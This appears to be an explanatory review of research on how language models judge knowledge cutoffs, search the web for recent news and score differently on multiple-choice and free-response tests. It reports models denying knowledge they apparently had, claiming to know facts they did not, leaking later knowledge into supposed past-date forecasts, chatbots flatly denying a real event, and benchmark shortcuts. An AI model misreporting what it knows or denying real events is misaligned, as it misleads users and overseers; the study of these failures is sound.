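When GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o lacked a fact because it was too recent, they nearly always said so. GPT-5's result is reassuring because its four dates nearly agree and it denied knowing essentially all 231 controlled facts from after its measured cutoff. It claimed to know just over half of the earlier facts, so it was not simply denying everything. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o denied knowing 96% and 97% of the facts from after their own measured cutoffs.

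Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but it continued to claim to know the answers for another seven quarters. The model may have been trained on a good deal of text about 2022 without retaining that year's monthly figures, in which case its claims would reflect the years its training data covered. Qian and colleagues did not test this explanation. The cutoff the model reports for itself is exactly the one Meta states, so a model can repeat its developer's date correctly and still misjudge which facts it knows.

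These end dates depend partly on the thresholds. When the researchers lowered both from a half to a third, Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six, so the close match for GPT-4o in the table does not hold at the lower thresholds.

Models with a known cutoff would be a good check on the method. Qian and colleagues tried small models trained only on text from before a fixed year, but these scored 25% to 30% both before and after that year, so there was no drop to detect. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) separately tested 15 models on economic data and found that their knowledge ended as much as eight months before the dates their developers stated.

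### "I do not know", followed by the right answer

In the recall prompt, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51. Of the facts it said it did not know, it got 75% right when they were from before its measured cutoff and 33% right when they were from after it. If researchers filtered a backtest by removing every fact GPT-5 claimed to know, they would keep 46% of the pre-cutoff facts, and the model would still get most of those right.

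There is only weak evidence that this denial is dishonest. It would be dishonest only if GPT-5 believed it knew the price. Unlike the MASK benchmark, FinDendro asks each question only once, and nothing in its recall prompt rewards a denial. The model also reveals its best answer in the same choice as the denial, so it is probably not trying to hide that answer.

Another possibility is that GPT-5 is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. This is hard to tell because "I do not know" does not state a probability. If it means "I have no idea", being right 75% of the time shows serious under-confidence. But GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a value, so it may say "I know" only when it is nearly certain. Someone who is 75% sure of an old share price could reasonably say that they don't know it and offer a guess. Under the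 scoring rule that deducts three points for an error, answering with 75% confidence scores zero on average, so abstaining would be just as good.

The 75% is an average that very different patterns could produce. GPT-5 might have been about 75% sure of every fact it denied knowing, in which case the denials fairly reported its limited confidence. Or it might have remembered about two-thirds of the facts perfectly and guessed at random on the rest, in which case it failed to recognise much of what it knew. Asking each question several times with different wrong options would help to distinguish these cases, since the model should choose a remembered value every time.

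For share prices, approximate memory could also explain much of the gap between GPT-5's 59% accuracy and its 5% claim rate. The options are roughly one typical monthly change apart, so a model that remembers Intel trading in the mid-fifties in early 2021 could pick out $55.51 without knowing the exact price. Its answer "I do not know this value" would then be true. However, the study does not measure how precisely the model remembers prices.

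Over-claiming is easier to judge. When Qwen3.5 9B said it knew a value, it was right 40% of the time, which is poor calibration under any reasonable standard for knowing, strict or loose. This may not be dishonesty, since the model may have no better information about its own reliability.

Models here state whether they know something only by choosing a multiple-choice option, and all the facts are financial ones from one country. Qian and colleagues caution that models may behave differently when they describe their knowledge in their own words or as a probability. The multiple-choice format may also affect the models' factual answers. On *evolveQA*, a benchmark summarised in *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), models often choose the current answer from a list but write an outdated one when there is no list. FinDendro's 76% may therefore be higher than the share of these figures that GPT-5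 could produce without a list of options.

### Answering from a past date

Telling a model to answer from a past date changes how often it claims to know the outcome much more than it changes its accuracy. With the ordinary predict prompt, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome already 39% of the time. When the prompt added that today was the last day of the month before, this fell to 1%, while accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3 70B's claims fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy. But DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%, although the instruction should have lowered them.

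GPT-5's denials here are not good evidence of dishonesty either. It was instructed to answer as it would have on 31 May 2023, when nobody knew the inflation rate for June, so "I do not know the outcome" follows that instruction. But it fails to follow the instruction to make a genuine prediction. With a past date in the prompt, it was right on 83% of the controlled facts from before its measured cutoff. It was right on only 39% of later facts, which it could not have remembered, and a backtest would count the difference as forecasting skill.

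This also happens without multiple choice. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 for the exact dates of unexpected events, such as the grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, and told them to pretend the date was before the event. The results include only events whose dates the model could give when asked normally. GPT-4o still gave the exact date in 67% of cases when the pretended date was a week before the event, and in 12% when it was a year before. Adding an instruction not to use later information reduced these figures to 38% and 3.5%. Even with that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the exact date for 98% of events when the pretended date was a week before.

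The prompt's wording also affects how much later knowledge models use. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that models use more of it when told "Assume today is" a certain date than when told to use only information from before that date. FinDendro uses the weaker "Assume that today is" form, so a stricter instruction might have lowered GPT-5's accuracy. Ding and colleagues also trained two Qwen 2.5 models to check whether an answer depends on information from after the given date, which reduced their use of later knowledge by about 38 and 42 percentage points.

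A past date can even lead a model to recall information unrelated to the data in the prompt. Jia gave models a month's economic figures and asked whether they pointed to good or bad times for investors. In one version, the figures were real but the date was off by five and a half years. When the false date fell in a crisis, such as late 2008, the newer models tended to make gloomier predictions. The effect was statistically clear in all six models from 2026 and in four of five from 2025.

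### Why a model needs two dates

Most users want an answer that is correct today, so a model has to detect when its knowledge may be out of date. To do this, it needs both its knowledge cutoff and today's date, because the chance that a fact has changed depends on the time between them. For example, a model whose knowledge ends in May 2026 has no reason to doubt that Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister if it assumes that it is still May 2026.

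The formula from Elbadry and colleagues shows how much an error in either date matters. For an office that changes hands every two years on average, it gives:

| Cutoff the model assumes | Date the model assumes | Apparent gap | Estimated chance of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 (correct) | October 2026 (correct) | 5 months | 19% |
| May 2026 (correct) | May 2026 (too early) | None | 0% |
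| May 2024 (too early) | October 2026 (correct) | 29 months | 70% |

The model in the second row would give the stale name without a warning. The model in the third row would express far too much doubt, and might decline to discuss 2025 even though it had learned plenty about that year. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a real case of this. In September 2025, Willison reported that Nano Banana, Google's image model, had described December 2024 as in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

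Developers can put the date in the system prompt. An earlier version of Anthropic's *System prompts* page gave the current date as an example of the information its chat apps give Claude at the start of a conversation. Testers who query a model through the API should not assume that it has been given the date.

Developers sometimes put the current fact in the system prompt. According to Willison, the prompt for Claude 4.6 included a line that Donald Trump was president and took office on 20 January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. The model had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and its knowledge ended too early to correct the impression that he was not president. Anthropic removed the line for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff. This method works for one prominent fact, but developers can't add a line for every fact that might have changed.

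### Whether a date in the prompt is enough

van Adrichem and colleagues tested what a date in the prompt changes inside a model. They compared the year that a model gives when asked with the year implied by its verb tenses, such as its choice between "is" and "was". Without any date in the prompt, both were within a year of the end of the training data for models trained to follow instructions. A model in use long after its training would therefore tend to assume too early a date unless someone told it otherwise.

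Putting a different year in the system prompt changed the models' stated year more often than their implied year. A small version of the open model OLMo 2, trained with a year in its system prompt, stated the new year in 94.6% of 351 trials, but its implied year matched in only 1.7%. Among larger models, Qwen3.5 27B always stated the new year, and its implied year matched 53% of the time. Gemma 3 27B stated the new year 30% of the time, and its implied year matched 26% of the time.

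The two years also come from different stages of training. The implied year forms while the model learns from its main body of text. Fine-tuning, a later stage that trains the model on examples of good replies, sets the stated year. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those examples, the model said the year was 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

The researchers did not test whether a model can judge that a prime minister may have been replaced, which is a different task from choosing between "is" and "was". But their result does show that a model can repeat today's date correctly while other parts of its behaviour still reflect the time of its training. Most models in Phan and Nguyen's test on Vietnam's provinces fit this pattern, but four newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, responded to a later date in the system prompt. These four gave only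 the old province for 6% to 70% of the addresses in one group when the prompt had no date, and for 0% to 38% when it had a date after the reform.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to decline questions about recent events. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two sizes of OLMo 2 for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the most recent host city of the Summer Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the models never declined, and 81% of their answers named a real but earlier instance. Afterwards, they declined 54% of the questions, and the share of invented answers fell from 15% to 5%. Some of those refusals were probably unnecessary, since the models had learned at least some of the answers.

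### Declining a question because of its date

*EvolveBench* tests whether models decline to answer when a question's date is too early or too late for them to have an answer. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about heads of state, company bosses, athletes' teams and the leaders of organisations. Some questions used a date before the first record, such as who was president of the United States in 1712. Others gave today's date as 1 October 2050 and asked who held the position now. The correct reply to both kinds of question was "Unknown".

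| Model | Declined, date too early | Declined, date in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 2% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 96% |

Eleven of the 15 models did better on dates that were too early than on future dates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models reject a date more easily when their training text has no answer for it at all, but cannot reliably tell whether their knowledge is recent enough for a future date. Llama 3 8B fits this explanation, since it almost always named someone for 2050, as if the last office-holder in its training text would still be in office. Phi-4 does not fit, and the study does not establish why.

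The wording of the prompt may explain some of these failures. It tells the model to output "Unknown" only if the answer does not exist. That makes sense for early dates such as 1712, when nobody was president of the United States. But there will presumably be a president in 2050, even though the model cannot know who, so a model that followed the instruction literally would give a name.

High scores are also hard to interpret. When Zhu and colleagues asked about ordinary dates, the prompt required a name and did not offer "Unknown", so the results do not show how often a model would have declined questions it could answer. Qwen2.5 7B recalled only about a third of the ordinary facts, and it may simply have said "Unknown" readily whenever that was allowed.

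The year 2050 also makes it unusually obvious that a model's information may be out of date. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so they only had to notice a gap of about 25 years, while the model with a May 2026 cutoff has to notice a gap of five months. A harder test would set the date a few months after each model's cutoff and mix offices that change hands often with ones that rarely do. Its scoring would also have to accept an answer that gives the last known name with its date and a warning, since after five months that name is still more likely than not to be right.

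## Chatbots that can search the web

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. An Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) was online by 8:35 that morning, New York time. Within hours of the raid, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied the capture and suggested that claims of it came from misinformation. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

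*Wired* called the false denials "expected behavior", because a model learns nothing after its cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagrees in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. It calls the failure a product defect, since OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search when a question needs it.

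The second test shows that the cutoff was not the real obstacle, but it doesn't show what changed between the tests. Marcus got better results from ChatGPT only a couple of hours after Barrett, and suspected that OpenAI had already patched the problem. By 5 January there was also far more news coverage to find. Perplexity's case is clearer because a spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which the Tow Center takes to mean that the system used less computing power on the answer.

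A cutoff of September 2024 would not justify a denial even from a chatbot with no web search, just as a model with a May cutoff cannot rule out a new prime minister in October. Perplexity's reply said that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but it also said, without giving a date, that no such invasion had taken place. The Tow Center is therefore too generous when it describes the reply as technically accurate on the basis of the first statement.

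### Where a search can go wrong

To answer a question about a recent event, a chatbot has to notice that its knowledge may be out of date, search, choose a source, extract the answer and report any remaining doubt. For the question "Who is the UK prime minister?", asked in October 2026, each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Notice that the answer may have changed | The model answers "Keir Starmer" from memory |
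| Search | The model says "I don't know" without using its search tool |
| Choose a source | The model relies on an article from June |
| Extract the answer | The model finds a report of the handover but gives the name of the outgoing prime minister |
| Report any doubt | The model finds only old or conflicting pages and names someone without a warning |

A user who sees only the answer "Keir Starmer" cannot tell which of these steps failed. Researchers can distinguish the failures by recording whether the model searched and which pages it cited.

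### Deciding when to search

Searching before every answer would prevent the first two failures, but searches cost money and make replies slower. Most chatbots therefore search only when an automated process classifies a question as needing a search. The companies do not disclose how this process works.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured these decisions from outside, using 400 multiple-choice questions, all written by a language model. Half asked about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half asked for general knowledge, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer", and each model could decide whether to use its developer's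 search tool. Ideally, a model would search for the news questions and answer the general knowledge questions from memory.

The table shows how often three of the models searched. A time cue is a word or number such as "2025", "recent", "current" or "today".

| Model | News, with a time cue | News, without a time cue | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
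| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast come close to the ideal, but they did not search the web for about a fifth of the news questions without a time cue. "Who is the UK prime minister?" has no time cue either, so adding the word "current" might make a chatbot more likely to search. This is a guess, because Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not test the same question with and without a cue. They sorted the questions by whether they had a cue after the test, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

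Mistral Small mostly failed at the second step. It did not search for 152 of the news questions, and for 90 of those it chose "Not enough information to answer". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. It almost never abstained on general knowledge questions, so it seems to have recognised that it lacked the news but did not search for it. A scoring rule that rewards abstention would give it credit for those 90 replies, although a search would probably have answered many of the questions.

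The prompts may explain some of the differences. The researchers told the models to search only for current information or obscure facts, but because of an error, GPT-5 mini never received this instruction. Grok 4 Fast received it and still searched for 90% of the news questions, so the instruction alone does not explain Mistral Small's behaviour. The study also covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its records of their searches were unreliable.

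### Six chatbots and the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how chatbots answer when there is every reason to search the web. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 five-option questions a day from each service's articles. One question was why NASA had cut short a launch rehearsal for its Artemis II mission in early February (the answer was a hydrogen leak). Six chatbots then answered all 2,100 questions, each using its own developer's web search.

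Every question began with the day's date, so the chatbots barely had to infer that it was about recent events. The questions also had no "I don't know" option, so a chatbot that found nothing useful had to guess.

| Model | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
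| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 means little. All the scores would have been lower if the questions had not been multiple choice, and much lower without search. Even so, four chatbots from 2025 correctly answered at least nine in ten questions about news that was usually less than a day old.

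When RealTime QA, the weekly news quiz, began in 2022, the best systems with retrieval scored roughly 60%. By 2024, according to Suzgun and colleagues, the leading systems had reached the low 80s. The comparison is rough because RealTime QA takes its questions from English-language news quizzes, such as CNN's, rather than from individual articles in six languages. But news only hours old should be harder to find than the main stories of the past week, so the improvement is probably real.

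### Most errors came from finding the wrong page or none

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Used a relevant source that gave different details | 32.7% |
| Found the right information but gave the answer in an unusable form | 9.2% |
| Overrode the source with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs | 8.2% |
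| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two causes account for 71.5% of the errors. Misreading the right source was rare, so better searching would help these chatbots more than better reading. The exact shares are uncertain, since all three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors. The shares also don't show whether the search engine lacked the right page or the model searched for the wrong words.

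Outdated information caused only 1.8% of the errors, which suggests that a chatbot that knows the date and searches the web will rarely give an outdated answer from memory. The true figure is probably higher, because an error caused by an outdated page can also be classified as one caused by a source with different details. On 17 February, the chatbots had to say how many residents of the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir the authorities had evacuated because of floods. BBC Arabic gave about 180,000. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, presumably an earlier count. That number was not among the options, and GPT-5 chose 10,000. Outside a multiple-choice test, it could have given the 50,000 figure with its source and date.

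Some of the errors in the second row may not be false statements, because the reference answer was whatever the BBC article stated, even where other sources disagreed. For example, the BBC put the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek* at about six million. Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from figures for each season and chose five million, which counted as wrong. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that many such answers would be defensible as general knowledge. The 32.7% therefore includes some disagreements between sources as well as mistakes by chatbots.

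Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they often relied on English pages that gave different details, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, while English maritime reports put the share at 10% to 12%, and GPT-5 answered 10%. The gap may be wider because the researchers sent every query from the United States, which may have favoured English results, and because BBC Hindi carries more of the local stories that chatbots handle less well in any language.

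Users cannot judge an answer by whether it comes with a link. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 98% of its replies but got 85% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 85% of its replies and got 94% right. Gemini 3 Pro was also the most prone to overriding what it had found, which caused 21% of its errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the other chatbots.

### Questions with a false premise

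Over four days, the researchers also changed one detail in each of the US and Canada questions to make its premise false. For example, the BBC had reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform, but in the altered question the researchers attributed it to the Heritage Foundation. In another question, they wrote that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at the age of 84 and asked for his birth name. The person who had died was his father, the civil rights leader.

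Each altered question had a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer" or "None of the above". The researchers tested each of four chatbots on 100 of these questions and separately checked whether each reply pointed out or corrected the false detail. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy is calculated from its reported gap behind Grok 4.

| Model | Counted as correct | Pointed out or corrected the false premise |
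|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from those days. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of cases. When asked about Jackson, it chose "Jesse Louis Jackson" without mentioning that the son was still alive.

Gemini 3 Pro was the best at spotting false premises, but Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. This result depends heavily on how the researchers counted abstentions. In this test, they count an answer as accurate if the chatbot abstained by choosing the sixth option. Elsewhere in the paper, they say a chatbot can also succeed by recovering the true facts, but the two rules can conflict. If a chatbot explains that the 53% figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform and then chooses 53%, the user has the correct figure and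 source, but the answer is wrong under the abstention rule.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out the false premise in 78 replies, but only 46 counted as correct, so at least 32 replies identified the error and then chose one of the other five options. Suzgun and colleagues treat these as failures to recover the right answer. Some may have been useful corrections, but the published totals don't show how many.

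Grok 4 shows the opposite pattern. It chose the sixth option at least 11 times without pointing out anything false. The researchers credit its search with recovering correct information despite the misleading question. But the correct option was usually an abstention, so Grok 4 may have found nothing to support the others. Such a reply avoids a false answer but leaves the user believing, for example, that Jesse Jackson Jr. is dead. The share of false premises that a chatbot points out is therefore the better guide to what users will learn, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were about equal on that measure.

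These alterations were subtle, and no fact-checker had written about them. Widely reported falsehoods may be easier to catch, because a search can find the correction. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on questions such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

A test made up entirely of false premises also rewards a chatbot for being suspicious. ChatGPT and Perplexity wrongly denied that the United States had captured Maduro, but both would have scored well if the capture had been invented. A fair test would mix false premises with surprising events that really happened, and count denying a real event as an error.

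### Admitting that a search found nothing

A chatbot without search can describe the limit of its knowledge with a date, as in "My training data end in May 2026." That date is much less informative once the chatbot can search, because the chatbot may well know about yesterday's events and still miss one from last month. It is more useful to describe the limits of the particular search, as in "I found no reliable source for this", "The latest page I found is from June" or "My sources disagree". If the chatbot did not search, it should say so and give its training cutoff.

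A chatbot's wording matters most just after an event. If someone had asked about Maduro minutes after the raid, before any news site had reported it, even a thorough search would have found nothing. The chatbot could have accurately replied "I found no reports of this," but not "That didn't happen." As the hours pass, finding no reports becomes better evidence that nothing happened, so the reply should also give the time of the search.

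Developers give their models different instructions about outdated knowledge. Suzgun and colleagues quote a published system prompt for Grok that describes its knowledge as "continuously updated", with "no strict knowledge cutoff". That description is reasonable for a chatbot that searches the web, but it gives the model no reason to warn users when it answers from memory. A Claude prompt from the same period instructs the model to date its answer and include a warning. The researchers did not test whether either instruction changes the answers.

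Pathirage and Srijomkwan provide some evidence that chatbots can admit a failed search. After searching, GPT-5 mini failed to answer 14.5% of all the news questions correctly. It chose "Not enough information to answer" on 12% and a wrong answer on only 2.5%. Grok 4 Fast chose "Not enough information to answer" on 12% and a wrong answer on 0.5%. Wrong answers therefore made up about 17% of GPT-5 mini's failures and 4% of Grok 4 Fast's, which is how AA-Omniscience calculates its hallucination rate. These results are encouraging, but the models were given the admission as an answer option. Some of the questions were also faulty, such as those that asked about "the article" without saying which one, and abstaining may be easier on these.

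In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let models reply in their own words. Half of their 1,188 questions had no definite answer, because nobody could know it (who won the 2030 football World Cup), the premise was false (how many eggs tigers lay) or the question was ambiguous (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). The other half were similar questions with known answers. Nine models answered all the questions, first from memory and then with up to ten searches of Wikipedia. The last row of the table is calculated from the published results.

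| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions: abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| The same, leaving out Hermes 3 3B | 52.7% | 50.2% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that search improves answers but harms abstention. The size of the harm varied by model. One small model, Hermes 3 3B, abstained over 30 percentage points less often with search, while the average for the other eight fell by only 2.5 points. For six of the models, abstention averaged 46.5% when they searched the open web and 50.2% when they searched Wikipedia.

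The content of the search results affected how often the models abstained far more than whether they searched. The six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that the question had no answer. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the search results, since people mostly write down what they know. The same imbalance could affect questions about changing facts, because news sites report when a prime minister leaves office but rarely report that one is still in office.

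However, the test has little to do with recent news. Replacing the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by only 0.3 points, so hardly any of the answers can have changed between those years. The test also uses AbstentionBench's broad definition of abstention, so it does not measure how often a model said that it had searched and found nothing. A more direct test would ask about recent events, hide the pages that report them from the search tool, and check what the chatbot tells the user.

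When Xie and colleagues told the six models that abstaining was a valid response, abstention on the unanswerable questions rose from 50% to 60%, and accuracy on the answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised abstention to 63%, so the models still tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

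## Why multiple-choice scores differ from open-ended scores

In the BBC news test, four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, but they picked each answer from a list of five. Users rarely supply such a list. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, estimate that at most about 7% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to check or compare answers. Nearly all the others required it to write its own response.

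A multiple-choice question only requires a model to recognise the answer, not produce it. Suppose a test asks "Who became UK prime minister in July 2026?" and offers Andy Burnham, Keir Starmer, Rishi Sunak and Liz Truss. A model whose training text ends in May 2026 cannot have learned the answer, but it has learned that the other three had already held the office, so it can choose Burnham by elimination. Without the list, it would have to guess a name or say that it doesn't know. Most multiple-choice tests have no "I don't know" option, so a model that doesn't know must guess, and the score does not distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge.

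### TruthfulQA with and without options

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early test of truthfulness, has both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. It contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The test is meant to catch falsehoods that models learn by imitating human writing.

In the main version of TruthfulQA, the model writes an answer. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it made no false statement, so "I don't know" and "No comment" were truthful. They also scored whether each answer was informative, because a model could otherwise get full marks by never answering. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Nearly two-thirds of its truthful answers were therefore uninformative.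 A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

The original multiple-choice version calculated the probability a model assigned to each reference answer, without showing it a list of options, and gave credit for the probability assigned to the true ones. No model did significantly better than random guessing. A model cannot abstain under this method, because the calculation produces a score even if the model would have written "I don't know".

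Other testers later began showing models all the options at once, which lets a model compare them. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), found that a simple rule could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The rule discards any answer that would make another answer true, since only one can be right. For example, if Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, so the first statement can't be the correct answer when both are listed. The rule also picks the odd one out, because several of the wrong options often repeat the same misconception. When Turner had a language model apply the rule, it scored about 67%, far above the 22% expected from random guessing.

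In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a version that has only two options, one true and one false, matched where possible in format and length. They also argued that models had probably not exploited the old version much, because scores on the two versions were closely correlated and nearly all models did better on the new one, whereas extra options should have helped models that were exploiting the old one. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, because random guessing scores 50% with two options, so most models would do better on the new version whether or not they had exploited the old one.

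The new version was also vulnerable. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the true answer from the options alone, and it was right on 83% of pairs it had not seen in training.

Comparing 83% with 79.6% requires a correction for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks blindly among n options for the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/n. Solving for k gives:

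k = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

The value of k is 66% for a score of 83% with two options, and 74% for Turner's rule with 22% as the chance score. Evans and colleagues' revision may therefore have reduced what the options reveal, but not by much. The comparison is rough because the two methods differ.

Some of the remaining clues are simple. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), 25% of the true answers in the two-option version open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A basic classifier using only six surface features, including hedging and word count, identified true answers 69% of the time. Removing 314 of the 790 pairs lowered this to 52% and left the ranking of 14 open models largely unchanged. The same kind of classifier was even more accurate on HaluEval QA, a hallucination benchmark, mainly because its false answers differ in length from its true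 ones.

### How far shortcuts extend

Choice-only shortcuts, which let a model pick the right option without using the question, are common in other benchmarks too. Chandak and colleagues trained their model the same way on several tests of general and specialist knowledge. The last column shows their results after the guessing correction.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options alone | Options alone, corrected |
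|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. A language model wrote many of the extra wrong options, which seem to have made the right answer easier to spot.

These results show how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary test. Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro after training on the options, but only 23% when they simply prompted it with the options and no question. A model that knows the answer also doesn't need to infer it from the options. To measure how much the options help in practice, researchers have to give the same models the same questions in both formats.

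### The same news questions in both formats

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots with web search on questions about the news of 6 April 2026. The chatbots answered the questions once with five options and once in free response without options, which produced 850 complete pairs of answers. They were right 86.9% of the time with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the replies. All three graders agreed on 95% of the replies, but no person checked a sample.

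Blind guessing explains only part of the gap. If the chatbots had known only the 71% of answers they got right in free response and guessed blindly among the five options on the rest, they would have scored about 77% on multiple choice. They actually scored 86.9%, about ten points higher.

The chatbots could not answer 29% of the questions in writing. If they got every other question right in both formats, they must have chosen the correct multiple-choice option for about 55% of those they could not answer in writing. Blind guessing among five options would give 20%. A score of 55% is roughly what we would expect if they could usually narrow the options to two.

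A question from the main test in February, about the rate of gun licences in British Columbia in 2023, shows how a list of options can help. GPT-5 found the number of licences and an estimate of the population, and calculated a rate of about 6.05%. This was an arithmetic error, as the two figures give almost 7%. GPT-5 then chose the option of 6,240 per 100,000 people (6.24%) because it was "very close" to its result, and that option was correct. In free response, it might have answered 6.05%, which a strict grader could have marked wrong.

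The remaining 13 points may also include some honest replies, because the graders had to mark hedged non-answers such as "I could not find..." as incorrect. A chatbot with weak evidence for an answer might reasonably withhold it in free response but choose it when it had to pick from a list. Admitting uncertainty would then lower its free-response score. The 70% to 71% figure combines these admissions with false answers, so it measures how often the chatbots succeeded but not how often they misled anyone.

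### Answering news questions without search

Suzgun and colleagues also turned off web search and repeated the February questions about the US and Canada. The models still answered 51% to 61% correctly, although their training data ended in January 2025 or earlier, more than a year before the news. Grok 4's score fell from 97% with search to 51% without it. After the guessing correction, the range is 39% to 51%, which is high for models that had no access to the articles.

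Older knowledge must explain some of this, because questions based on news stories don't always test recent facts. An article about a murder-for-hire case led to a question about which government department houses India's foreign intelligence service. Another question was about the average audience of *Dawson's Creek*, a series that ended in 2003. A model can also use older knowledge to make an informed guess. Hydrogen leaks had delayed NASA's Artemis I mission in 2022, so a hydrogen leak was a sensible choice in a question about what interrupted the Artemis II rehearsal.

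The options also helped models guess the answer. In the question about gun licences, one option was "exactly 355,678 licenses per 100,000 residents", which is more than three per person. Two more options gave totals, although the question asked for a rate. A model with no information about British Columbia could rule out all three and have a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two.

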